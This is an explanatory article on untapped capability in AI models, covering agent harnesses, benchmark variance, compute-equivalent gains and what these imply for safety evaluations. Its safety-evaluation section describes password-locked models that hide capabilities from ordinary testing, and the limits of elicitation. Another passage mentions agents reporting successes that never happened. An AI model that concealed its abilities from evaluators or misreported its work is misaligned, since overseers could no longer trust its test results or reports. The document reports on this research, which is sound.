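# Untapped Capability in Existing AI Models: Harnesses, Tools and Integration into Work

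## Models, harnesses and the three gaps in question

Capability overhang is work that existing artificial intelligence (AI) models could do but that nobody gets out of them. The term appears in forecasts of AI progress, safety testing and economic policy, with different meanings. Some writers mean that the software around a model may be poor. Others mean that people and firms have good software but use it for very little. Both groups claim that large gains would come even if no laboratory trained a better model, and some forecasters count those gains as a reason to expect very powerful AI soon.

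### What a model does on its own

The models at issue are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each is a trained network with fixed weights that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how software converts the input into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text.

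A model does not open files or run programs by itself. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, because its weights don't change. Any relevant information therefore has to be in its context, which is everything the model receives for that call. The context window limits the total length of the context and the output.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model is not an agent by itself. It needs at least a memory that carries information from call to call and tools that act on something outside the model. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that supplies them, and an agent is a model and a harness working together over many steps. Engineers also use "harness" for a program that runs an AI system through test tasks and grades the results. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness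 a harness*, distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent harness acts during the task and an evaluation harness acts afterwards.

### One small task, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a worked example in which a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test here is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.

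The harness first assembles the context (standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the programmer's request) and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request to run the test command. The model can only write that request; the harness executes it and adds the result, three failures, to the context. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and the harness adds those too. On the third, the model specifies an edit and requests another test run. The three tests that failed now pass. On the fourth, the model writes a short report and requests no tool, which signals the harness to stop.

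A developer can also end a run by capping the number of passes or the money spent. In this example, a cap of two passes would have ended the run before the edit, and the agent would have failed a task well within the model's ability.

The same model gets much less done if any one of these pieces is removed. Without file access, it cannot read auth.ts and can only guess at the code. If it can read and edit files but not run code, it can propose a plausible fix, but it cannot find out which tests fail or whether the fix works. The result, as Macedo describes it, is agents that report successes that never happened, with nothing in place to check them. Without a record of earlier steps, the second call would be identical to the first, and the model would keep requesting the same test run.

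People do the harness's job by hand when they paste an error message into a chatbot, run the code it suggests and paste the next error back in. The software removes the labour and the waiting, which are most of the difficulty in a task of two hundred steps.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical agents, reduces the loop to three procedures that act on the current state, s, which consists of the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. Procedure C builds the context from s, and the model produces an action from that context. Procedure U carries out the action, collects the result and updates s. Procedure T checks whether to stop, and the cycle repeats if it should continue. The agent is the model and harness together, so by this definition a test score belongs to the pair.

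### The parts of a harness

Harnesses differ in how much engineering goes into each of those procedures. Tools are the most visible part. In a coding harness, they are functions that read, search and edit files or run commands, often alongside web search. Each tool comes with a description, which takes up room in the context.

Space in the context window is scarce because the context grows with every pass. Bolin notes that one request could trigger hundreds of tool calls and fill the window. To free space, harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. This loses detail, and Anthropic warns users that instructions from early in a conversation may not survive it.

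Memory consists of notes that the harness keeps outside the model and brings back later. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the previous conversation, but the harness loads a file of notes that Claude has saved in earlier sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

Planning can be as simple as a to-do list. For *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test harness for software tasks in which the model uses a tool to rewrite a short list. The harness puts the current list back into the context and adds a reminder if the list goes several rounds without a change. It also provides subagents, which are separate runs of the model that start with a fresh history, do part of the job and return a report. The main agent's context grows by the length of the report rather than by everything the subagent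 read.

Stopping rules affect scores. Hu and colleagues cut the limit on one benchmark from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money, so their results apply to agents working under the lower limit. Gertler and colleagues add two parts that govern what an agent may do. The sandbox sets the technical boundary around the agent, and the permission model determines which actions inside that boundary need a person's approval.

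### From a hundred lines to a product

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form. Its harness let PaLM-540B, a Google model, alternate between "thoughts" and actions. The three actions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context for later steps to build on.

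A modern harness can be nearly as small. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the entry for mini-SWE-agent in the public index of Python software, puts the agent itself at about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is bash, the ordinary command line. Every step simply adds to the history, and each command runs independently of the last. With Gemini 3 Pro, a model that Google has since superseded, it solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. (Macedo's definition requires a harness to manage actively what enters and leaves the context. Read strictly, that would disqualify mini-SWE-agent, which seems a good reason to prefer the looser definition of Wang and colleagues.)

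Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run the same loop but surround it with many more instructions, tools and controls. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts instructions written for the specific model, the tool list, a message about file and network permissions, any project instructions and the working directory's path. Its tools include a command line, a planner and web search, and users can connect others. Claude Code adds subagents, written procedures that load only when needed, snapshots that let users undo file edits, and several permission modes.

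These are native harnesses, which a model's developer ships for it, and they complicate any comparison. Developers train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues observe, so a model may do badly in an unfamiliar one for reasons that have little to do with the harness's design. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) wrote a small harness partly because no model in their study could have been trained with it.

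### Reading a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to grade the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem report from a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated tests determine whether the agent's change solves the problem. The main score is the pass rate, the percentage of tasks solved.

Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. That is a gain of ten points, or a sixfold increase. The test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one in the first harness and six in the second. All three descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them affects how large the gain seems.

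Three further measures deal with repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of ten, its pass@1 on that task is 40%. If two of those ten runs are picked at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one is a success (pass@2) and a 13% chance that both are (pass^2). Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified.

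A user can achieve the higher pass@5 figure only with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks answers, to tell which of the five attempts is right. Without one, the figure includes correct answers that the user can't identify, so it can overstate how much unused capability is available.

Identical runs differ because models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always produce the most likely next token, but small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests still change the output. Agents magnify these changes. When one different word leads to a different command, the command returns a different result, which alters the context for every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of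 their tokens, and the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. The models were open-weight and well short of the strongest available. The more capable of them gave more consistent results across attempts, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest models.

An agent's pass rate can also stay stable while the set of tasks it solves changes, because tasks that switch from fail to pass offset some of those that switch from pass to fail. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, includes two sets of first attempts that were designed to be identical, both at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 passed in only one of the two sets.

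In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six pairings of agent and model the same machine-learning task 52 times each. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the range of the six averages. When they compared pairings on three runs apiece, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The study covers only one task, and the pairings were close in quality, but a two- or three-point gain from a new harness is still weak evidence of improvement if it was measured only once.

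### Three gaps

The debate about unused capability runs together three comparisons.

One of the three gaps, the tool gap, is between a model with no tools and the same model with some. It can be enormous, as the failing test shows, because a model that cannot run code cannot check a repair. But tools do not always help. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, access to Wikipedia raised accuracy at checking factual claims from 56.3% to 60.9%, compared with reasoning alone, but lowered accuracy on questions that required facts from several articles from 29.4% to 27.4%. Among the failures the researchers examined, invented facts were the main cause without Wikipedia and did not appear with it. With Wikipedia, however, some failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and there were more reasoning errors.

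The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a given test and what it could do with the best harness and prompting. The term comes from safety testing, where underestimating a model is dangerous. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, advised testers to add a safety margin for improvements that a developer, or a thief with the model's weights, might make later. It ran early experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to see how large the margin should be. Nobody knows what the best harness is, so every estimate of this gap is a comparison with the best one tried so far. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that even a commercial harness tuned for SWE-bench would add more than the step from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 did.

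The adoption gap is the difference between what available products can do and what people and firms use them for. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares the abilities of AI tools with how a typical customer uses them, and calls the difference the overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, instead defines the overhang in terms of the value that people, businesses and countries capture. These are different quantities, since a firm could use an agent all day and capture very little value. OpenAI's main measure compares how much reasoning the model does for heavy users and for typical ones. The company, which sells the product, concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do.

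Evidence for one of these gaps is not evidence for another. An experiment that shows tools beating no tools does not measure how much today's users are missing, because the leading products already have tools. A better harness may raise a benchmark score by ten points, but a benchmark task comes written down, with its files in place and a test to grade the answer. In an office, the task may not be written down, or the agent may lack permission to open the customer database, so the improvement may never reach anyone's work. A survey that finds most employees using a chatbot as a search engine does not show that a better harness for the same model could be built. The gaps can also move in opposite directions. When a company ships a much better harness, the elicitation gap narrows, but the adoption gap initially widens because the product can do more while customers still use it as they did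 before.

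## The argument that existing models are held back

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the model had a capability overhang. He argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of GPT-4's abilities, and that people would discover it over the coming years (republished in Willison, 2023). Clark was referring to unknown abilities, whereas OpenAI now uses the phrase mainly to describe customers getting too little out of its products.

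Later writers have turned this observation into a longer argument:

1. Models hold capability that default use does not show.
2. Tools, context, memory and better harnesses release it.
3. Releasing it is cheaper and faster than training a better model.
4. So large gains would arrive even if base models stalled, and forecasts based on base models alone are too slow.

A base model is the network after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, among other things.

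One half of the conclusion can be true without the other. A forecaster who extrapolates training compute leaves out gains from better harnesses and may well predict progress that is too slow. But a forecaster who extrapolates agents' benchmark scores has already included those gains, because the scores depend on the harness as well as the model, and adding a further allowance would count them twice. Hardly anyone denies that existing models have some hidden capability, but the claim about a stall depends on how much they have.

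### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Much of the forecast rests on growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. He expected it to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold in the four years after GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the obvious handicaps that models have by default.

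Aschenbrenner first described a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Language models worked like that until researchers began asking them for step-by-step solutions, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. He estimated that this change was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems. He also cited a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that harnesses, tools and similar techniques typically improved models as much as multiplying their training compute by 5 to 30 would. This multiplier is now called compute-equivalent gain.

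Half of the examples on his list aren't harness gains. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and other post-training change the model's weights. A longer context window also requires the developer to build and train the model to use it. The remaining examples are chain-of-thought prompting, tools and harnesses. For harnesses, he reported that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, the larger test from which SWE-bench Verified comes, but 14% to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent.

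The mixture matters when he turns to METR's results. GPT-4's base model solved 5% of METR's agent tasks, the version OpenAI first released solved 20%, and later post-training, tools and harnesses together raised this to nearly 40%. Post-training produced the first increase, which quadrupled the score, while harness work accounts for at most part of the second, which nearly doubled it. Small details of a harness could still make a large difference. METR's version of the ReAct loop did very poorly until its engineers added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long.

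Aschenbrenner thought three further changes would turn the chatbot into an agent and then into a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could hire much as it hires a person who works from home.

The first was what he called the onboarding problem. GPT-4 resembled a clever new employee five minutes into the job, with no knowledge of the company's documents, code or past conversations. He suggested that a very long context might supply that knowledge.

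The second was time to think. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and several million would correspond to months. Researchers had found that a program for the board game Hex could make up for having a tenth of the training compute by using about 16 times as much compute during play. If language models behaved similarly, ten thousand times as much thinking might be worth roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute, about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought "relatively small" algorithmic changes might be enough to achieve this gain.

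The third was the ability to use a computer as a person does, with email, video calls and ordinary software.

He argued that companies must do a lot of tedious work to fit a half-capable model into their procedures, whereas a drop-in worker would need very little. Firms might therefore still be integrating older products when the drop-in worker arrived, and he predicted that its economic effect would come as a jump, which he compared to a sonic boom.

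Aschenbrenner assumed that base models would keep improving, and did not argue that they could stall without much loss. He said that the drop-in worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, and acknowledged that unhobbling might get no further than "expert chatbots". His essay supports the second half of the conclusion much more than the first.

### The examples two years on

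Aschenbrenner also listed five ways the models of 2024 were still held back. Developers have worked on all five, partly in the harness and partly in training.

| Limitation in 2024 | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | Harnesses save notes and load them into later sessions | Harness |
| Cannot use a computer | Agents run commands, edit files and search the web, and some operate a browser | Both |
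| Answers without thinking first | Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer | Training |
| Only short exchanges | Agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one request | Both |
| No background on the user's work | Harnesses load project instructions and connect to outside tools | Harness |

Longer context alone does not solve the onboarding problem. ezyang (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, argues that an agent has to build up much of its context through experience, as a human engineer does. Nobody knows what will happen when a feature goes live until it does, and a better harness does not shorten that wait. This limits premise 3, because some of what a model lacks takes calendar time to acquire.

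In the coding example, GPT-4 solved at most 23% of SWE-bench with Devin, then an early prototype. A newer model now solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified with the 100-line mini-SWE-agent. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Verified is a selected subset, but with such a minimal harness, most of the improvement has to come from the models.

Aschenbrenner was right that models had a great deal to gain from more time to think, but too optimistic about how easily the gains would come. James Tillman, writing for the research group Forethought (2026), uses the term compute extrapolation for a model's ability to keep improving when it is allowed to think for longer than it did in training. For example, a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might keep improving when a user allows it a million. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, seem to have lacked this ability.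 Tillman says that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as maths and hacking, where a model can easily tell whether it is getting closer to an answer.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, made the case more generally in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, written when GPT-5 was current. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew of most of the abilities that people have since found in it by prompting it better, building harnesses and studying its internals. Companies now move to the next model so quickly that they leave each one largely unexplored. People also tend to treat what they don't know as if it did not exist, so Alfour expects them to consistently underestimate the overhang.

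Nina Panickssery replied that there was no substantial overhang and asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do. She excluded using enormous amounts of compute at inference time, which she considered too inefficient to count. Alfour answered with methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and harnesses, rather than the tasks she had asked for. In her experience, models failed because they lacked raw intelligence, for instance on difficult bugs or on unfamiliar code with complicated logic. She also pointed out that a perfect prompt for one task contains human labour and insight, so the model does less of the work.

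Alfour replied that people know far more about using models than they did three years ago and will know far more again in another three. On this view, a person's failure to think of examples today is weak evidence unless that person has tried hard to improve a model and failed. The argument is reasonable, but it makes premise 1 very hard to test, since an advocate can always point to techniques that nobody has invented yet. The bugs that Panickssery mentioned are also inconclusive. Models have since become much better at fixing them, but this would support Alfour only if the old models could have done as well in a better harness.

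Another commenter did name tasks: running a simulated vending-machine business, and the open-ended projects of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents operate computers. The commenter saw far fewer lapses of judgement in Claude Code and blamed weak harnesses for the lapses elsewhere. Anthropic similarly thought that many of Claude's mistakes in running a small shop came from a lack of careful prompts and convenient business tools. Harnesses could plausibly be holding models back on these tasks, but the commenter also credited Claude Code's advantage to more training on coding, and a sceptic replied that models are simply worse at operating graphical software than at programming. Nobody in the exchange had tested the same model with a different harness.

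The commenter who replied most fully agreed that there was an overhang but thought it had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. In the commenter's view, reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and reinforces whatever succeeds, has already drawn out most of the capability that was easy to reach, at least on tasks like those in training. There might still be a gap on messier work. The commenter suggested estimating its maximum size by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks it trained on. Using vast amounts of compute might make capabilities available 6 to 12 months early, but at a much higher price.

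A third critic doubted that the best harness available three years later would help AI Village more than a model six months newer. The critic noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with a fuller set-up, and that METR's early efforts to improve its own agents had produced smaller gains than about six months of post-training at the laboratories. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) later gave this view some support, since the two commercial harnesses did not clearly outperform METR's default ones.

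The comparison gives companies a good reason to put their engineers on training today, and it counts against premise 3 while new models keep arriving. But it barely weakens the claim about a stall, when there would be no next model to wait for. If training stopped, the same engineers could spend years on the last model instead of months, and nobody has seen what that would produce with a model of this kind.

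One commenter proposed a better test of whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the greatest possible effort at elicitation. Premises 1 and 2 would look strong if an 18-month-old model in a current harness closed most of the gap, but if it closed only a tenth, a stall would be a serious loss.

### Whether reasoning training counts

The commenter who favoured waiting conceded that the rise of reasoning models showed there had been an overhang in post-training. Aschenbrenner's supporters can say the same about his second ingredient. One objection is that reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it produces a new model whose gains should be credited to training.

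Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates two effects of reinforcement learning in the first reasoning models. The training improved results somewhat even with the length of the chain of thought held fixed. The larger gain came from the trained model's ability to use much longer chains productively, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples. Reinforcement learning used very little compute compared with pretraining, which suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the underlying ability. Yet a user could not have got the same result by letting the pretrained model run 30 times as long, because it would not have used the extra tokens well.

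Whether gains from further training count as untapped capability therefore depends on who is using the model and for what purpose. A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it as a laboratory does, so it must wait for the developer to release something new. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further, so a safety tester estimating what a thief could achieve should include those gains. The claim about a stall also depends on which training stops. Reinforcement learning could continue if only pretraining stopped, but if all training stopped, further gains could come only from the harness and from compute spent when the model is used. Aschenbrenner's figures apply mostly to a halt in pretraining alone.

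The defence also weakens as post-training grows. A small amount of reinforcement learning can plausibly be described as drawing out capability a model already had. But one participant in the LessWrong exchange noted that xAI had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, and it is hard to claim that training on that scale added no new capability.

### The price of avoiding a training run

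Premise 3 is clearly true of some improvements. A programmer can write a better tool description in an afternoon, and Alfour says there are still massive returns to spending an hour on prompting techniques. Giving a model more time to think is different, because it uses more compute every time the model runs.

According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires roughly 1.4 factors of ten more inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it runs. This is close to the rate that Aschenbrenner borrowed from Hex. At this rate, ten thousand times as much inference compute would substitute for about 2.9 factors of ten of training compute (4 divided by 1.4), or roughly 700-fold, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of a thousandfold.

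But 1.4 factors of ten is a multiple of about 25, so a task that cost $1 in compute would cost the user $25 every time, whereas a developer pays for a larger training run once and spreads the cost over every later use. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, but cautions that a higher cost does not by itself mean worse value. An agent may cost more because it now completes a task that would have taken a person a week, so the useful comparison is with what a person would charge for the same task.

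Extra inference suits rare and valuable problems better than routine work. A company might pay 25 times as much for one important proof, but not for every customer email. Inference also substitutes for training better on some tasks than on others. MIRI reports that larger models gain more from each token on hard, long tasks, and that models with more training score higher at any inference budget. A stall in training would therefore hold back progress most on the difficult work people hope to give to agents.

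The management scholar Ethan Mollick holds that today's models could have a transformative impact as they are. Dwarkesh Patel rejects the optimistic view in general. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls slow adoption an excuse for capabilities that models lack.

### What follows for safety evaluations

Many safety policies rely on capability thresholds. A developer or regulator names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and requires stronger safeguards if the model demonstrates it. Alfour worries that these tests measure only what testers can get a model to do. By the time testers see a model cross a threshold, its full capability may be far beyond it, and so may that of models already on sale.

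The safety argument has to establish much less than the economic one. For safety testing, it doesn't matter whether elicitation is cheap or whether waiting for a new model would work better, because one determined attacker with one good method is enough to draw out a dangerous capability.

Direct evidence also comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran frontier models with large compute budgets on tests of cybersecurity, software, maths, academic work and healthcare. It concluded that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. The Decoder, a news site, reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. AISI also found that raising the token limit on hacking tasks increased estimates of models' time horizons. The budget is a limit set in the harness, so evaluators can correct this error by raising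 it if they are willing to pay for more compute.

The size of the correction depends on what else the evaluators allow. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, combined larger budgets with context compaction and repeated attempts. In some runs, the model also received minimal feedback on whether its answer was correct. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets such feedback automatically, because the break-in either works or does not. Someone working on a pathogen would have to run experiments to get it. An evaluation without this feedback may therefore understate the danger of cyberattacks more than the danger of pathogens.

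Compute extrapolation makes the problem worse. When a model stops improving beyond a certain budget, testers can simply run it up to that budget. But if it keeps improving at a hundred or ten thousand times the compute it used per task in training, testers can't afford to find out what a government or a wealthy company could make it do. Forethought's essay lists this as one of the main consequences of the change.

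Testers can also look for hidden abilities in other ways. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal certain capabilities only in response to a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples, or writing the start of its answer, worked fairly well, while steering its internal signals did not. The experiment shows that a model can have an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal, though here the researchers had hidden it on purpose. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several ways in which fine-tuning could also fall short. For example, a model may do better by using some inhuman strategy than by imitating the human demonstrations in its training examples.

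Untapped capability matters more when a model's weights are public, because outsiders can keep improving the harness and the post-training for years after release. A risk assessment done on release day can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing.

Legal thresholds have a related weakness. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models with systemic risk, and that California's AI safety law also relies on a compute threshold. An old model's training compute stays the same when someone gives it a better harness or lets it run a thousand times longer before answering.

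Closer testing also has a drawback, which Alfour raises in criticizing both METR and AI Village. Evaluators who build weak agents give false reassurance, but those who build strong ones in public do the developers' work for them and show everyone else how to get more out of the model. Evaluators could keep their best methods private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the elicitation was any good.

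## Expressing harness gains as training compute

Testing the claim that better harnesses are cheaper than better models requires a common unit for their gains. Six extra points on a programming test and nine on a maths test are hard to compare with each other, let alone with the benefit of a larger training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring all these gains in training compute. Aschenbrenner's multiplier of 5 to 30 comes from this survey.

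Suppose a model trained with compute C scores P(C) on a benchmark, and the same model with some enhancement scores P*. Let C' be the training compute a model would need to reach that score without the enhancement, so P(C') = P*. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C. The definition assumes that developers use each amount of compute as well as possible, which includes balancing model size against the amount of training text.

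If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score, an enhancement that adds 7 points has a gain of 10^(7/10), or about 5. The gain is very sensitive to how fast the score rises with compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same 7-point enhancement has a gain of 10^(7/2), or more than 3,000.

Davidson and colleagues applied this arithmetic to a method of training verifiers for maths, in which people check every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. The method raised accuracy by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

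### The estimates of 2023

The survey reports no new experiments. It mostly collects cases from published papers in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

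They sorted the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They used "scaffolding" more narrowly than most writers do now, to mean programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.

| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
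|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Tools | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
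| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on one programming test | None | 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on one maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Data | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

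In a summary under the same title, Epoch AI reported that some of these techniques offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the compute for fine-tuning, not the researchers' labour or the added cost of each answer, which is high for the search agent and the verifier. At the exchange rate MIRI reports, using 80 times as much inference compute would by itself substitute for about 23 times as much training compute, so the search agent's gain of "over 10" may owe little to its design.

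Like Aschenbrenner's list, the headline range combines gains from harnesses with gains from further training. Even the two tool techniques in the table needed further training. The survey's main results give a figure for only one agent harness, LATS, and that figure comes from a test of writing short programs, which a model without a harness can also attempt.

### Where the conversion fails

The gains depend heavily on the task. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even with access to a translation system. More training compute tends to help on most tasks at once, so a gain on arithmetic equivalent to 20 times the training compute doesn't make a model as useful as one actually trained with 20 times the compute. The survey also used the largest gain within each benchmark, and the original researchers had some incentive to pick benchmarks that made their methods look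 good.

A poor comparison model can also inflate the figure. The estimate of 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had received too little training for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it should have and chain of thought looked better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. An eighth gave 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer tests also involved less maths, so undertraining may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the estimate for the best-known technique in the survey fell from 9 to 2 or less, which is good reason to think the other estimates could be off by a factor of several.

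Agents pose a worse problem, because no amount of training compute lets a bare model run code. On a task that requires running code, C' does not exist and the ratio is undefined. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent harness with another instead, but they had little data. Their one attempt estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS over the simpler ReAct loop on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. The estimate relied on a straight line through two data points, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI has never published the training compute of either model.

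Gains from several techniques do not simply multiply. If they did, ten techniques each worth a fivefold increase in training compute would together be worth a nearly ten-million-fold increase, which is implausible. In one case from the survey, the developers of the programming system AlphaCode added six techniques one after another to the same small model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when techniques are applied to the same task, but said they had too little data to measure how fast.

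That gap in the data also prevented a reliable forecast. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, extended the survey to estimate how quickly compute-equivalent gains grow over time, and so how much more dangerous a model might become after someone published or stole its weights. They called their trend estimates "very rough" and concluded that a proper forecast needed experiments, above all on how enhancements combine. They also wanted tests of dangerous capabilities, since an average over ordinary benchmarks might not apply to those capabilities.

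Even a clean comparison between a small model and a large one can mislead. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), an optimised harness let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion-parameter version in a basic harness on HotpotQA. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, Davidson's method would equate the harness gain with at least a fourfold increase in training compute. But the agent was worse at the harder problems in the optimised harness than in the original one. A model with four times the training compute would normally be better at those too, so the two improvements are equivalent only on average. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting from such gains the parts due to overfitting to the test and to extra inference compute. The remainder is the most that could carry over to new tasks.

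### Reasoning, re-estimated

Developers now train several of the 2023 techniques into their models. Training on human instructions and preferences was already standard when the survey came out, and developers now also train models to reason step by step and call tools. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that such training now replaces much of what coding harnesses used to do. The harness usually still handles voting among several answers. Applying the old multipliers to a current model would count many of the gains twice.

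In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match one trained to reason. It based the estimate on a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Roughly half of that gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking it made possible.

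The estimate has its own weaknesses, since Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. But the gain was broader than most of those in the 2023 survey; only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement. In the survey's second calculation, simply asking for a chain of thought was equivalent to less than a doubling of training compute on most benchmarks. The tests differ, but the figures fit Ord's evidence that longer thinking helps mainly after training.

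### Generations, dates and prices

In its 2024 experiments, METR compared the gains from its harnesses with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, so it did not need a scaling curve. It built four harnesses of increasing complexity and tested agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering research questions. In the most complex harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

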